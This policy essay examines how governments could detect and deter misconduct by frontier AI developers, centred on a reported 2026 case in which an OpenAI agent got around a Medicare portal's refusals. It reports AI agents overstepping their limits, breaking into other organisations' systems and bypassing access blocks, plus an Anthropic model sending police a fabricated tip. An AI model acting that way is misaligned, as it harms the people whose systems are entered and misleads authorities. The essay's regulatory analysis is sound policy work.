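In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was looking for information about public spending on medicines. It visited a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and the portal refused some of its requests. The agent found a way around the block and reached non-public files, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Most of the following dates come from the same account:

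| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gets around the portal's block | 0 |
| August | OpenAI discovers what happened | 44 to 74 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public Medicare mailbox | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia, which runs the portal, tells the government's cyber security centre | 89 |
| Late September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | about 98 |

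OpenAI found the break-in during a review of its models' misbehaviour, which it had started after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Without that attack, OpenAI might have started looking much later. The company blamed the delay between August and 10 September on "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Researchers normally use the mailbox to report security flaws, and staff check it only once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

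HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email. The company knew about the break-in by then, though it isn't clear whether Altman did. Regular contact with a developer's leaders evidently doesn't guarantee that a government will hear about an incident.

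The agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records. Marles called the impact "relatively minor". No complaint could have revealed the breach to the public, because patients had lost nothing and so had nothing to notice. Services Australia might have found traces in its own logs, but it apparently learned of the break-in from OpenAI's email. Even an alert citizen with the right to complain to eSafety would have had no code to cite, because the online safety codes cover services offered to Australians and the content they carry.

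### What the Rapid Review would change

Albanese's government ordered a Rapid Review by several agencies, published its 18 recommendations on 10 November and accepted them all. It has not released the full report, which Albanese suggested was for reasons of national security, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The main recommendations would change four things:

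- AI companies might have to report misaligned behaviour (conduct their models' developers didn't intend) and break-ins by agents within a fixed time.
- New protections would make it safer for companies to report incidents, near misses and security flaws.
- Companies could face criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance", and perhaps a separate offence of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by a model they developed.
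- Government agencies would get clearer instructions on how quickly to pass reports on.

Several of these recommendations ask the government only to "consider" or "explore" a change, so accepting them commits it to little. The government has promised a law that would make reporting compulsory and plans to introduce it in 2027. So far it has said only that companies must notify it "rapidly".

The criminal offence would depend on the same hidden evidence as any other rule about conduct, because prosecutors would have to prove which precautions the company took. A prosecution would also require an investigation first, and the Australian Federal Police said they had not investigated OpenAI because nobody had formally reported a crime.

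A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the Medicare delay. If OpenAI had been required to report within 72 hours of learning about the break-in, the government would have heard between 4 August and 3 September, depending on when in August the company found out. Even the earliest of those dates is 47 days after the agent entered the portal. To shorten the time before a developer discovers a break-in, a rule would have to require developers to check their agents' records within a set time, which would cost them much more than sending a report.

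Other developers have also been slow to notice incidents involving their models. A model at Anthropic sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and the company took 72 days to detect it, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. Google took about four months to confirm a break-in by its Gemini model. The article's author works for a security company that could benefit from alarm, but he attributes the 72-day figure to Anthropic itself. These cases suggest that a regulator would still miss a good deal even if it knew everything a developer knew.

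### Comparing the tools

A regulator can combine several sources of information. They differ in how much they reveal, and in how far the developer controls them:

| Tool | What it can reveal | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Policies, risk assessments and selected test results | The developer writes it |
| Compulsory information requests | Records of anything the developer has noticed | The regulator chooses the questions, and the developer finds the answers |
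| Incident reports with deadlines | Failures the developer has noticed | The law sets the deadline, and the developer first decides whether an event qualifies |
| Outside testing | What the tested version of a model can do | The tester designs the test, but often needs the developer's permission |
| Evaluators inside the company | Everyday conduct and internal models | Whoever appoints the evaluators, and the company if it can restrict their access |
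| Protection for employees who report | Conduct and internal models, including facts managers would prefer to hide | Individual employees |

Documentation is the easiest evidence for a regulator to obtain, but also the easiest for a developer to shape. California and New York have passed laws requiring large frontier developers to send officials quarterly confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. As Kwon and Casper point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), the laws ask for summaries rather than the underlying test data. Neither law gives officials an independent way to check the summaries, so they may be unable to tell an accurate one from a flattering one.

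A compulsory request can reveal more, if the regulator asks the right question at the right time. The European AI Office has already used such requests to ask developers about safety and security. But if Australia had been able to ask OpenAI in July whether its agents had entered any government system without permission, OpenAI could honestly have answered no, because it didn't find out until August that they had.

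The victim's log may be the best independent record of a break-in. TechRadar points out that the system an agent accesses creates its own log, so the agent's account needn't be the only evidence. A regulator could compare the developer's incident report with the victim's log and ask the developer to explain any omissions. But old systems may keep poor logs, and small organisations may never read theirs.

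### How quickly, and about what?

Existing deadlines for reporting incidents vary. According to Kwon and Casper, as of January 2026 California allowed 15 days to report a critical safety incident and New York allowed 72 hours, and both shortened this to 24 hours when there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The GPAI Code's deadlines range from two to 15 days.

The definition of an incident probably matters more than the number of hours developers have to report one. A law limited to "critical" or "serious" incidents might not have covered the Medicare break-in, because reading aggregate statistics is far from catastrophic. But a regulator would want to know that an agent had got around a refusal before another agent does the same to a hospital.

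American guidance published in October defines control incidents in a way that leaves out some break-ins, according to TechRadar. If an agent obeys malicious instructions planted in a web page, the guidance treats it as having followed instructions, so a break-in caused that way doesn't count as a control incident. An organisation whose files the agent deleted would suffer much the same harm either way.

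A very broad definition would overwhelm the regulator with reports. Astra received serious flags at a rate of 0.063% in OpenAI's coding simulation. At that rate, an agent that carried out a million tasks a day would generate 630 reports daily. A workable rule might therefore require an immediate report whenever a model enters someone else's system without permission, and monthly totals for less serious misconduct. Australia already uses reporting of near misses, or accidents that almost happened, in aviation and health care, according to Tsipursky's *AI near misses*.

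The law also has to specify when the reporting period begins. If it begins when a company has confirmed the facts, the company can postpone the deadline by continuing to investigate. It would be better to begin at the first reasonable suspicion and accept a short, incomplete report that the company corrects later.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside testing is the most direct way for a regulator to learn what a model can do, although no practical number of tests can rule out rare failures. Testers also need access. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) warned that Britain's AISI relies on voluntary cooperation, which doesn't guarantee that it will see a model before release or hear about an incident. Testing the public version may also reveal little about an internal version with fewer safeguards.

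In October, after the Medicare break-in, the Australian parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). The committee's final report proposes giving embedded evaluators "employee-like access" to a developer's systems and activities, according to *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman. The report's 46 recommendations don't bind the government.

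Such an evaluator might be able to search agents' logs, read internal discussions of test results and see which models staff use. At OpenAI, an evaluator could have alerted the government in August, as soon as staff discussed the Medicare break-in. The evaluator might not have found it in June, since the company's own employees had the same records and missed it.

American nuclear plants, for example, already have government inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data, as Kwon and Casper note. An AI developer may be harder to inspect, because its models and experiments change much faster than a reactor does. But the nuclear example weakens the argument that trade secrets make permanent inspectors impossible. Inspectors can sign confidentiality agreements and be held responsible for leaks.

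Developers have shown some support for independent evaluators. Amodei's principles for AI legislation, set out in a November essay, include them, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. A company that lets evaluators in voluntarily can also ask them to leave, or keep them out of a particular project. A legal right of access would prevent that, though evaluators who spend years beside a company's staff might still come to share their outlook or hope for a job there.

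Distance is a bigger problem for Australia. The committee suggests that companies training their models overseas could meet the same requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes, so Australia would not have to send evaluators to California. However, AISI, a leading member of that network, has no guaranteed access itself. If a developer refused to show AISI a model, Australia would have nobody with inside access to ask.

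### Employees who know

An employee can reveal things that no document or test would show, such as a manager's decision to ignore a warning. Kwon and Casper suggest that insiders may be the only reliable source of information about breaches involving internal models.

Legal protection for employees who report concerns is uneven. California's law requires large frontier developers to let some employees report concerns anonymously inside the company, and to update them monthly on any investigation. This protection covers staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who found the Medicare logs might not be covered. New York's law, as Kwon and Casper describe it, has no equivalent protection.

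Former employees told the British committee that commercial pressures, restrictive contracts and financial disincentives can keep staff quiet, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. A ban on dismissal wouldn't remove all of these. A legislature could also make contract terms unenforceable if they stop staff from speaking to a regulator, and prevent companies from cancelling an employee's shares as punishment.

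### Should a company pay for what it reports?

A company that reports a break-in gives the regulator evidence against itself. Limited-use protection restricts how authorities can use that evidence in later enforcement, but they can still punish the company using evidence they find on their own.

The Joint Select Committee's October letter recommended expanding this protection for information that frontier developers disclose voluntarily, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The final report extends the idea to information that companies must give certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity. The government accepted the Rapid Review's recommendation to explore something similar, but has not said whether its law will include it.

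There is a case for protecting companies that report faults, even though the law already requires them to report. A regulator often can't tell when a company has stayed silent, and a frightened company can satisfy a reporting duty with two vague paragraphs. Protection gives the company's lawyers less reason to remove useful details. Other developers could then fix the same fault, and victims could secure their systems sooner.

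The objection is that a company could neglect a cheap safeguard, report the resulting break-in the same afternoon, and leave the regulator to build a case from other evidence, most of which the company holds. The company and the regulator would also dispute what counts as independent evidence. Investigators would use the report to decide where to look, so the company could argue that everything they found afterwards came from it.

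Some invented numbers show the trade-off. Suppose a break-in carries a fine of $10 million and concealing it carries another $30 million. If the company says nothing, there is a 10% chance that the regulator will find out. The expected cost of silence is then:

0.1 × ($10 million + $30 million) = $4 million

Without protection, reporting costs the full $10 million, so a company that cares only about money stays silent. With protection, a company that reports pays only if the regulator can prove the case from other evidence. If the chance of that is 30%, reporting costs an expected $3 million, and the company reports.

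| Rule | Expected cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection, 10% chance of discovery | $10 million | $4 million | Silence |
| Limited-use protection, 10% chance of discovery | $3 million | $4 million | Reporting |
| No protection, 50% chance of discovery | $10 million | $20 million | Reporting |
| No protection, 10% chance of discovery, $100 million fine for concealment | $10 million | $11 million | Reporting |

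Protection does weaken deterrence in this example. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million and makes a break-in 60 percentage points less likely. Without protection, the safeguard saves the company an expected $2.4 million, so it is worth buying. With protection, it saves only $1.8 million, so the company doesn't buy it. But protection lowers the expected cost of a break-in only from $4 million to $3 million. The $10 million fine was never much of a deterrent, because the company planned to hide the break-in.

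The table also suggests two ways to avoid the dilemma. Embedded evaluators who raised the chance of discovery to 50% would make reporting a failure cheaper for the company than hiding it, even if it had no protection and faced the full fine. A very large penalty for concealment could do the same, provided courts would impose it. Until a regulator has one or the other, limited-use protection seems worthwhile if it covers only prompt and complete reports. A company that repeats the same failure has less claim to protection, since the first report was meant to prevent a recurrence.

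### Information the regulator needs before it can ask

These tools all require the regulator to have legal power over the company and its models. For internal models, establishing that power can depend on information that only the company has.

Companies have good reasons to use models internally before releasing them, or without ever releasing them. Staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, because refusals get in the way of research. An internal model may also be able to change the company's code or start training other models. It can therefore be more dangerous than the public version, and fewer outsiders know about it.

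Kwon and Casper examined how EU rules, the California and New York laws and a proposed US federal law would treat internal models. A regulator normally decides whether an activity falls within its jurisdiction, then demands information, checks compliance and punishes any breach. With internal models, it can be unable to take the first step. To establish jurisdiction, it needs facts such as how much computing power went into a model and what the company uses it for, but it may have no power to demand them until it has jurisdiction.

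A federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would require developers of advanced systems to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. But officials can't send a request to a company they don't know is covered. The bill also prohibits a developer that hasn't complied from deploying its system, but defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company. A developer could therefore run a powerful model internally for years without violating that ban. This would arguably breach the duty to cooperate, but officials might never find out unless an employee told them.

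New York's law partly solves this by making large frontier developers register with the state and renew their registration every two years. The register identifies the companies but not the models they run. The California and New York laws require a developer to review its risk assessments when it decides to use a model "extensively" internally. Neither law defines the word, so a company could describe months of daily use by hundreds of engineers as continued testing.

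The regulator's position is stronger in Europe, but still uncertain. The AI Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use. An explanatory passage adds that a general-purpose model counts as being on the market once its provider builds it into such a system. Kwon and Casper read this as bringing most working internal models within the Act, and they argue that the exemption for scientific research wouldn't cover models that speed up commercial development. No court has confirmed this reading. Even if they are right, the AI Office would mainly see the company's general safety framework and any serious incident reports for a purely internal model, because the GPAI Code ties its detailed Model Reports to placing a model on the market.

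Australia could create the same circular problem when it drafts its new law. The government hasn't decided how to define a frontier AI company, and Piper Alderman lists computing power, capability and revenue among the possible tests. Under a capability test, the regulator would need to know what an unreleased model could do before it could show that the company had to let anyone examine the model. Revenue is much easier to check from accounts, but a small company with wealthy investors could train a dangerous model before earning anything.

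A law could instead require any company that uses more than a set amount of computing power to train a model to register it, whether or not the company plans to release it, and punish those that don't. Officials could then use their powers without first proving how capable the model was. The threshold would cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones that needed less computing power to train, and it would need regular revision.

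The register would also go out of date quickly. Kwon and Casper describe a model that a company assesses in January, then retrains daily and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be able to do considerably more, yet the company can classify every change as too small to report. A quarterly summary might not reveal this. The company could keep a continuous log of changes for officials to inspect, but the officials would need the expertise to recognise when a series of small changes had produced a substantially different model.

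## Do developers have reason to sign and to obey?

A regulator that discovers a breach also needs a penalty that the developer would pay to avoid. For a company that cares only about money, a fine deters a breach when

*p* × *F* > *G*

Here *p* is the chance that the regulator detects the breach, proves it and collects the fine, *F* is the fine, and *G* is what the company gains by breaking the rule, through lower costs or extra sales.

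### How large are the fines?

In Australia, the maximum penalty for a company that breaches the 2024 standard is now probably A$54.6 million. If an Australian dollar is worth 70 US cents, that is about US$38 million, which Anthropic earned roughly every five hours in the third quarter of 2026. For the industry's own codes, *F* is zero until the company disobeys a direction to comply, so the penalty wouldn't deter a first breach even if detection were certain.

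Parliament has already tried to make the penalties a stronger deterrent. The *Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Act 2024* raised the penalty for breaching a standard from 500 to 30,000 penalty units, but it also switched off a general rule that treats each day of some continuing breaches as a separate contravention. Where that rule applied, a company more than 60 days late could in principle have owed more under the old penalty than under the new one. The Digital Duty of Care will tie fines to global revenue from late 2027.

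The EU's maximum fine already grows with the company. It is €15 million or, once worldwide turnover passes €500 million, 3% of turnover in the preceding financial year. For a company growing quickly, the maximum therefore depends heavily on which year counts. Anthropic's revenue was $4.585 billion in 2025 and $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses and $131.7 billion cash*. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports another $16.96 billion in revenue for the third quarter. If the year is counted back from the date of the decision, as in EU competition law, a fine imposed in December 2026 could reach about $138 million. By waiting until January, the Commission could raise the maximum to at least $1 billion.

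These figures are not equally reliable. US rules require audited annual accounts in a prospectus but allow unaudited interim ones, so Anthropic's 2026 figures are best treated as unaudited. OpenAI is still a private company, and the figure of about $13 billion for its 2025 revenue comes from leaked financial statements, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI Revenue Surges To $13 Bln, But Losses Continue To Mount* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) cites an anonymous source for OpenAI's third-quarter revenue and notes that the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently.

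Press reports often give a much larger number, the annualised run rate, which projects recent sales over a full year. Anthropic's was about $81 billion at the end of October. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026) points out that this isn't the same as reported annual revenue. No authority could legally base a fine on the run rate, 3% of which would be $2.4 billion. OpenAI's run rate was $50 billion in October, according to a source cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), and shouldn't be used to calculate a fine either.

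### How low detection cancels a large fine

Suppose a developer saves $20 million by not reviewing its agents' records. The table shows how likely a maximum fine would have to be to outweigh that saving, and the expected fine if the chance is only 2%.

| Maximum fine | Basis | Chance needed to deter | Expected fine at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, US$38 million | Fixed maximum for a company | 52% | $0.8 million |
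| EU, $138 million | Anthropic's 2025 revenue | 15% | $2.8 million |
| EU, $390 million | OpenAI's 2025 revenue (leaked) | 5% | $7.8 million |
| EU, $1 billion | Anthropic's revenue for January to September 2026 (unaudited) | 2% | $20 million |

At 2%, only the last of these fines comes close to deterring the breach. Authorities also seldom impose the maximum fine. If the company expected to pay a tenth of it, the chance needed to deter the breach in the last row would rise from 2% to 20%. For misconduct that only the developer's own staff can see, the actual chance may be lower than 2%.

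A percentage fine can also fail to deter because the gain from a breach can grow with the company. If skipping a safety test earns a developer 1% of its annual turnover, a fine of 3% of turnover deters it only when the chance of being fined exceeds one in three, whatever the company's size. If the gain is more than 3%, the fine won't deter the developer even when it is certain to be fined.

A breach that lets a developer release a popular model a month early could easily be worth more than the $20 million in the table. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by $10 billion in October alone, equivalent to about $830 million of extra revenue a month. The profit from releasing one model early would be much smaller, because only part of that growth could have come from any one model and Anthropic spent about 55% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year.

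### Losses that aren't fines

The formula treats a fine as the only cost of getting caught. The Commission can also restrict a model's availability, which could cost a company far more. A developer with sales of $5 billion or more a month, a fifth of them to EU customers, could lose more from one month without those customers than from the largest fine in the table.

Civil claims can be larger still. Anthropic's 2025 accounts include $1.5 billion for settling *Bartz*, a case authors brought over the company's use of pirated books. That is almost 11 times the maximum EU fine based on the same year's revenue. But copyright is an unusually strong basis for a claim, because American courts can award a set sum for each work without proof of financial loss. Australians whose health statistics an agent read without permission would struggle to show any loss.

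A company can also owe more than it owns. Trout calls such firms "judgment-proof" in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). A company that would be bankrupt if it owed one billion dollars has no reason to care whether it owes fifty billion instead. Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, so it could pay any of the fines above. The damage from a catastrophe could exceed that sum, and a small developer might be unable to pay for a moderate accident.

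Concern for their reputation should give developers reason to prevent some failures even without a regulator. Anthropic got nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue from two customers, and many of its large clients have no long-term contract, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. Anthropic could therefore lose a lot of money if its coding agent damaged one of these companies' systems. But Trout, who works for an AI insurer, argues that markets discipline companies better for harm to their customers than for harm to outsiders. For example, a bank may keep paying for an excellent coding agent even after the agent breaks into somebody else's network.

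The revenue figures are consistent with that. Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% and OpenAI's by nearly 50% in the third quarter of 2026, when the public learned that both companies' models had broken into other organisations' systems. Revenue might have grown even faster without the incidents, but there is no sign that customers left in large numbers.

Anthropic's shareholders now have something to lose as well. The company was worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market, so a 1% fall in its shares would cost them about $13 billion. Its chief executive and six co-founders together own about 10% of the company. An investigation might not cause such a fall, though, because investors had read about the incidents before they bought the shares.

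### Signing without obeying

Developers have stronger reasons to sign a code than to obey it. A signatory to the GPAI Code can be fairly sure that officials will accept its method of compliance. If officials rejected a method that a non-signatory had devised, that company might have to repeat its tests and delay releasing a finished model. Avoiding that risk could be worth more than the legal fees.

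The company gets this certainty when it signs, but it bears the cost of compliance every day afterwards. Signing helps the regulator find breaches only by making the company send more documents. Cooperation may even reduce scrutiny. According to Mondaq, the AI Office sent its copyright requests to companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks about compliance, so joining those talks may have been enough to avoid a formal request.

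A company that already has good procedures but dislikes some of the Code's wording has reason to comply without signing. Meta may have refused to sign for this reason, but a company that wanted to do less and argue about it later would also have reason to refuse.

### When does Australia get a global change?

A developer that objects to a country's rule can also delay a release there or leave. Which it prefers depends on whether it can confine the change to that country, as well as on how much it earns there. In the following invented example, a developer makes a profit of $300 million a year in Australia:

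| Requirement | Cost of complying only in Australia | Cost of changing everywhere | Cost of leaving | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check users' ages | $10 million | $60 million | $300 million | Local age check |
| Remove a dangerous ability during training | $200 million | $40 million | $300 million | Global change |
| Finish three months of outside tests before release | $50 million | $4 billion | $300 million | Delay in Australia |
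| Let inspectors examine every internal model | Impossible | $500 million | $300 million | Leave |

A company can easily limit an age check to Australian users. But if a rule requires it to remove an ability during training, it would have to maintain a second model to confine the change to Australia, so even a mid-sized market can change the product for everybody. (Lawyers call this the "Brussels effect" when the strict rule comes from the EU.) If the rule also accepts a filter on the model's answers, however, the company could switch the filter on only in Australia. A regulator that wants a global change therefore has to consider which methods of compliance its wording permits.

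So far eSafety has mostly obtained local changes, such as the age checks that Character.AI added for Australian users. Hugging Face's new terms of use seem to be an exception, because a platform would normally apply one set of terms to everyone who uploads a model.

The last row of the table is the most worrying for frontier AI. In November 2026 the Australian government proposed mandatory standards for all frontier companies that want to operate in the country, according to Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*. The standards would require security controls "across all stages of development and deployment", Piper Alderman reports. A company can't secure its laboratory for its Australian customers alone, so it would have to accept the rule everywhere or leave the Australian market. If it left, it could still develop the same models overseas.

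However, leaving would probably cost more than one year's profit. Customers who switched to a rival might not come back, and a withdrawal would attract attention in other countries. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI is involved in building a huge data centre near Sydney, and Australia has land and renewable energy that AI companies want. The parliamentary committee has recommended licensing such facilities, but the proposed standards concern power, water and location, as Piper Alderman explains. The government would have to add a condition the committee didn't propose to use the licences as leverage over models.

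Australia could also make it easier for developers to stay. If it asked for the same evidence as the European Commission, a developer could mostly resubmit existing documents. Australia's rules would then add little to what developers already do, except where Europe failed to enforce its own. The government hasn't yet settled the penalties, which Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said would be "significant" (Mayger, 2026, *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*). A fixed maximum similar to the present one would have little effect on whether a developer stays or leaves.

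### Companies with nothing in the country

A fine is worth much less when the company has no local office, staff or bank account. An Australian court can order the payment, but American courts generally refuse to collect another government's penalties. So *p* can be close to zero even if the regulator has proved the breach.

Regulators get round this by acting through companies that have a local presence. Australian law provides for notices that require search engines to delete links and app stores to remove apps. Apple and Google removed OmeTV after eSafety wrote to them about it. A similar approach might work for frontier models, because many businesses reach them through cloud companies. Anthropic's Fable 5, for example, was available through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. But the online safety notices deal with particular kinds of illegal content, and eSafety probably could not use them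 against an agent that breaks into networks.

The AI Act generally requires a foreign provider of a general-purpose model to appoint a representative in the EU. This gives officials someone to contact and hold to the provider's duties, but it doesn't guarantee that they can collect a $1 billion fine. Collection is a less serious problem with the largest developers, because they want to keep their revenue from European customers.

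### Pressure from Washington

Most frontier developers are American, so the US government can weaken a foreign regulator's threat. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum that threatened tariffs against countries whose digital taxes, fines or regulations he considered unfair to American companies. A tariff on Australian beef or European cars could cost far more than a fine would raise. Even if the US never imposes one, a developer may conclude that the foreign regulator will settle for less, which reduces both *p* and *F*.

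The US government also has powers over developers that Australia lacks. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two new models, according to Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*. Anthropic suspended both models worldwide within hours, and they stayed offline for 19 days. Weiss Ratings, an investment newsletter, had an interest in making the risk sound dramatic. But Anthropic also warned investors that government actions could reduce its revenue and disrupt its business, as Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports.

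The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. An Australian or European evaluator working inside the company would presumably have lost access too. A foreign law could then require a developer to admit an inspector while an American order prohibited the developer from doing so. The developer would almost certainly obey the American order. Governments that want embedded evaluators may therefore need an agreement with the US government as well as a law of their own.

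### Why a developer might want its rivals bound

Competition increases the gain from breaking a rule. Suppose two developers can each spend three months testing a new model or release it at once. The table gives one developer's profit, using invented numbers, and its rival faces the same choice:

| | Rival tests | Rival releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | $1 billion | $300 million |
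| Developer releases at once | $1.2 billion | $600 million |

Releasing immediately is more profitable whatever the rival does, so both developers do it and each earns $600 million. If both had tested first, each would have earned $1 billion. Neither can achieve that alone, because a developer that tests while its rival releases immediately earns only $300 million.

A $1 billion fine could remove the incentive to release early. If a company expects its rival to test, releasing early gains it $200 million, and a 20% chance of the fine would cancel that gain. If it expects the rival to release early, the gain is $300 million and the chance has to be 30%. Enforcement against one company therefore reduces what the others give up by complying. The White House Accord carries no penalties, so it can't give companies much assurance that their rivals will test.

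Anthropic had pledged to pause development of a model if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped the pledge when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One defence of the change is that a pause by one careful company could let less careful ones take the lead. But Anthropic also dropped the pledge as it became harder to keep, which is when outsiders would most have needed it. Both points favour a rule that also binds the company's rivals and that the company can't revise.

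Developers are still under pressure to release new models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for developers to slow down, but within weeks his company released Opus 5.5, following OpenAI's release of Astra. Anthropic has also committed to spending about $900 billion on computing and infrastructure. Many of these costs are fixed, while its customers mostly pay for what they use, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, so slower growth could leave it short of cash. A company in that position will find it hard to delay a profitable model voluntarily.

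On 9 September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, Reuters reported. A company might do this because it wants to be careful but fears losing customers to less careful rivals, or because it hopes one federal law will replace stricter laws in California and New York. The call alone is therefore weak evidence of OpenAI's motives.

A national rule also leaves out foreign competitors. According to *The China Clause* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026), Anthropic told investors that tighter regulation in the West could let companies in less regulated countries develop faster. This worry is reasonable, but it is weaker for rules that cover all models sold in a market. The EU's duties apply equally to Chinese and American models sold in Europe.

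### Rules that small companies can't afford

Critics of the large developers say they are interested in regulation because expensive rules keep out smaller competitors. If outside evaluators, safety staff and reports cost a frontier developer $30 million a year, that would be less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026, but 73% of its 2023 revenue of $41 million.

Comparing the burden with revenue exaggerates it, because investors were paying most of Anthropic's bills. Anthropic spent about $592 million in 2023 (its revenue plus its operating loss), and $30 million would have been 5% of that. That is a real disadvantage for a new company, but it probably wouldn't stop one that can raise hundreds of millions of dollars to train a model. The EU's fines could be harder on small companies. The maximum fine of €15 million is three-quarters of a year's sales for a company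 with a turnover of €20 million, although the Commission would be expected to set a proportionate fine.

Not all the evidence fits the critics' explanation. The large technology companies' lobby group complained that the GPAI Code was too burdensome, and small teams published training data summaries while OpenAI and Google had not. Anthropic also listed its positions on AI safety as a business risk because they could lead to "political backlash" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). This is weak evidence, since lawyers list almost every possible risk in a prospectus.

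A large developer can also want its rivals to be careful and be pleased that the rule is expensive for them. The specific provisions it requests are better evidence of its motives than its general support for regulation. A developer worried mainly about safety should accept strict tests for its own most capable models and an exemption for small companies whose models are far behind. One that wants protection from competitors has more reason to ask for a licence that every company must buy at the same price.

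## Would another design hold developers better?

A government that distrusts negotiated codes has four main alternatives. It can write the duties itself, or pass a law that imposes a general duty of care. It can make developers publish their own safety frameworks and follow them, or it can license private bodies to supervise them. The table gives a rough comparison:

| Design | Speed | Technical knowledge | Independence from the firms | Power to detect breaches | Ease of revision |
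|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated code | Slow if delay pays | Strong | Weak in drafting, better at approval | Mostly complaints and companies' own reports | Needs new talks |
| Duties set by government | Depends on parliament | Limited by the government's staff | Strong | Strong if the law guarantees access | Easy if a regulator can update the rules |
| General duty of care | Slow to pass | Companies choose the methods | Strong | Investigations and lawsuits | Expected precautions rise automatically, but new harms may need a new law |
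| Developers' own frameworks | Fast | Strong | Weak | Weak without audits | Easy, including for the developer |
| Private regulators or insurers | Slow to set up | Strong if they can hire specialists | Depends on who chooses and pays them | Good if they work inside the company | Easy |

### Duties set by the government

Australia changed its mind about AI law within a year. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 favoured voluntary guidance and small changes to existing laws, according to Baker McKenzie. In July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised national AI standards backed by legislation, and on 10 November, after the Medicare break-in, his government extended the plan to frontier developers. These "AI Standards" would be legal duties, and have nothing to do with the industry standards that eSafety writes. Piper Alderman lists six obligations for frontier companies:

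- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks from their models
- allow independent evaluation of the models
- notify the government of incidents rapidly
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes

A new regulator would enforce the duties with "significant penalties". The Australian AI Safety Institute, which sits inside the industry department, would assess the models, Information Age reports. The institute had begun testing frontier systems by July, according to the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*. If an assessment found that a developer had failed to safeguard its agents' internet access, the regulator could presumably seek a penalty without first negotiating a code. But the government hasn't published a procedure, a draft law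 or a starting date.

The government also hasn't decided what counts as a serious risk, how much access evaluators will get to a company's secrets, or whether directors could be personally liable. White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that the announcement requires "rapid" notification, while Tony Burke, the cyber security minister, told reporters that it should happen "immediately". If notification only has to be rapid, a developer could spend a week investigating first, which a requirement to notify immediately would hardly allow.

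Industry has no announced role in drafting the law. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reports that the Office of AI, a unit in the prime minister's department, will draft it, with a bill expected in early 2027. The government has promised consultation, which lets companies comment on the law but does not give them provisions of their own to defend.

Companies could still end up writing much of the detail. The fifth obligation requires them to write their own frameworks, and the sixth refers to future rules without specifying who will write them. In a statement quoted in iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*, ministers said the Institute would provide expertise "as global standards evolve". Some of the detail may therefore come from international bodies, where the large developers are also likely to have a say.

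The best reason for a government to write the duties itself is that it can demand things no company would offer in negotiations, such as access to models the company uses only internally. It can also apply the duties widely. *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* (Neely, 2026), which relies on another firm's briefing, reports that an earlier consultation paper, from September, proposed safety conditions for frontier AI training. The November plan covers every frontier company that wants to operate in Australia, wherever it trains its models.

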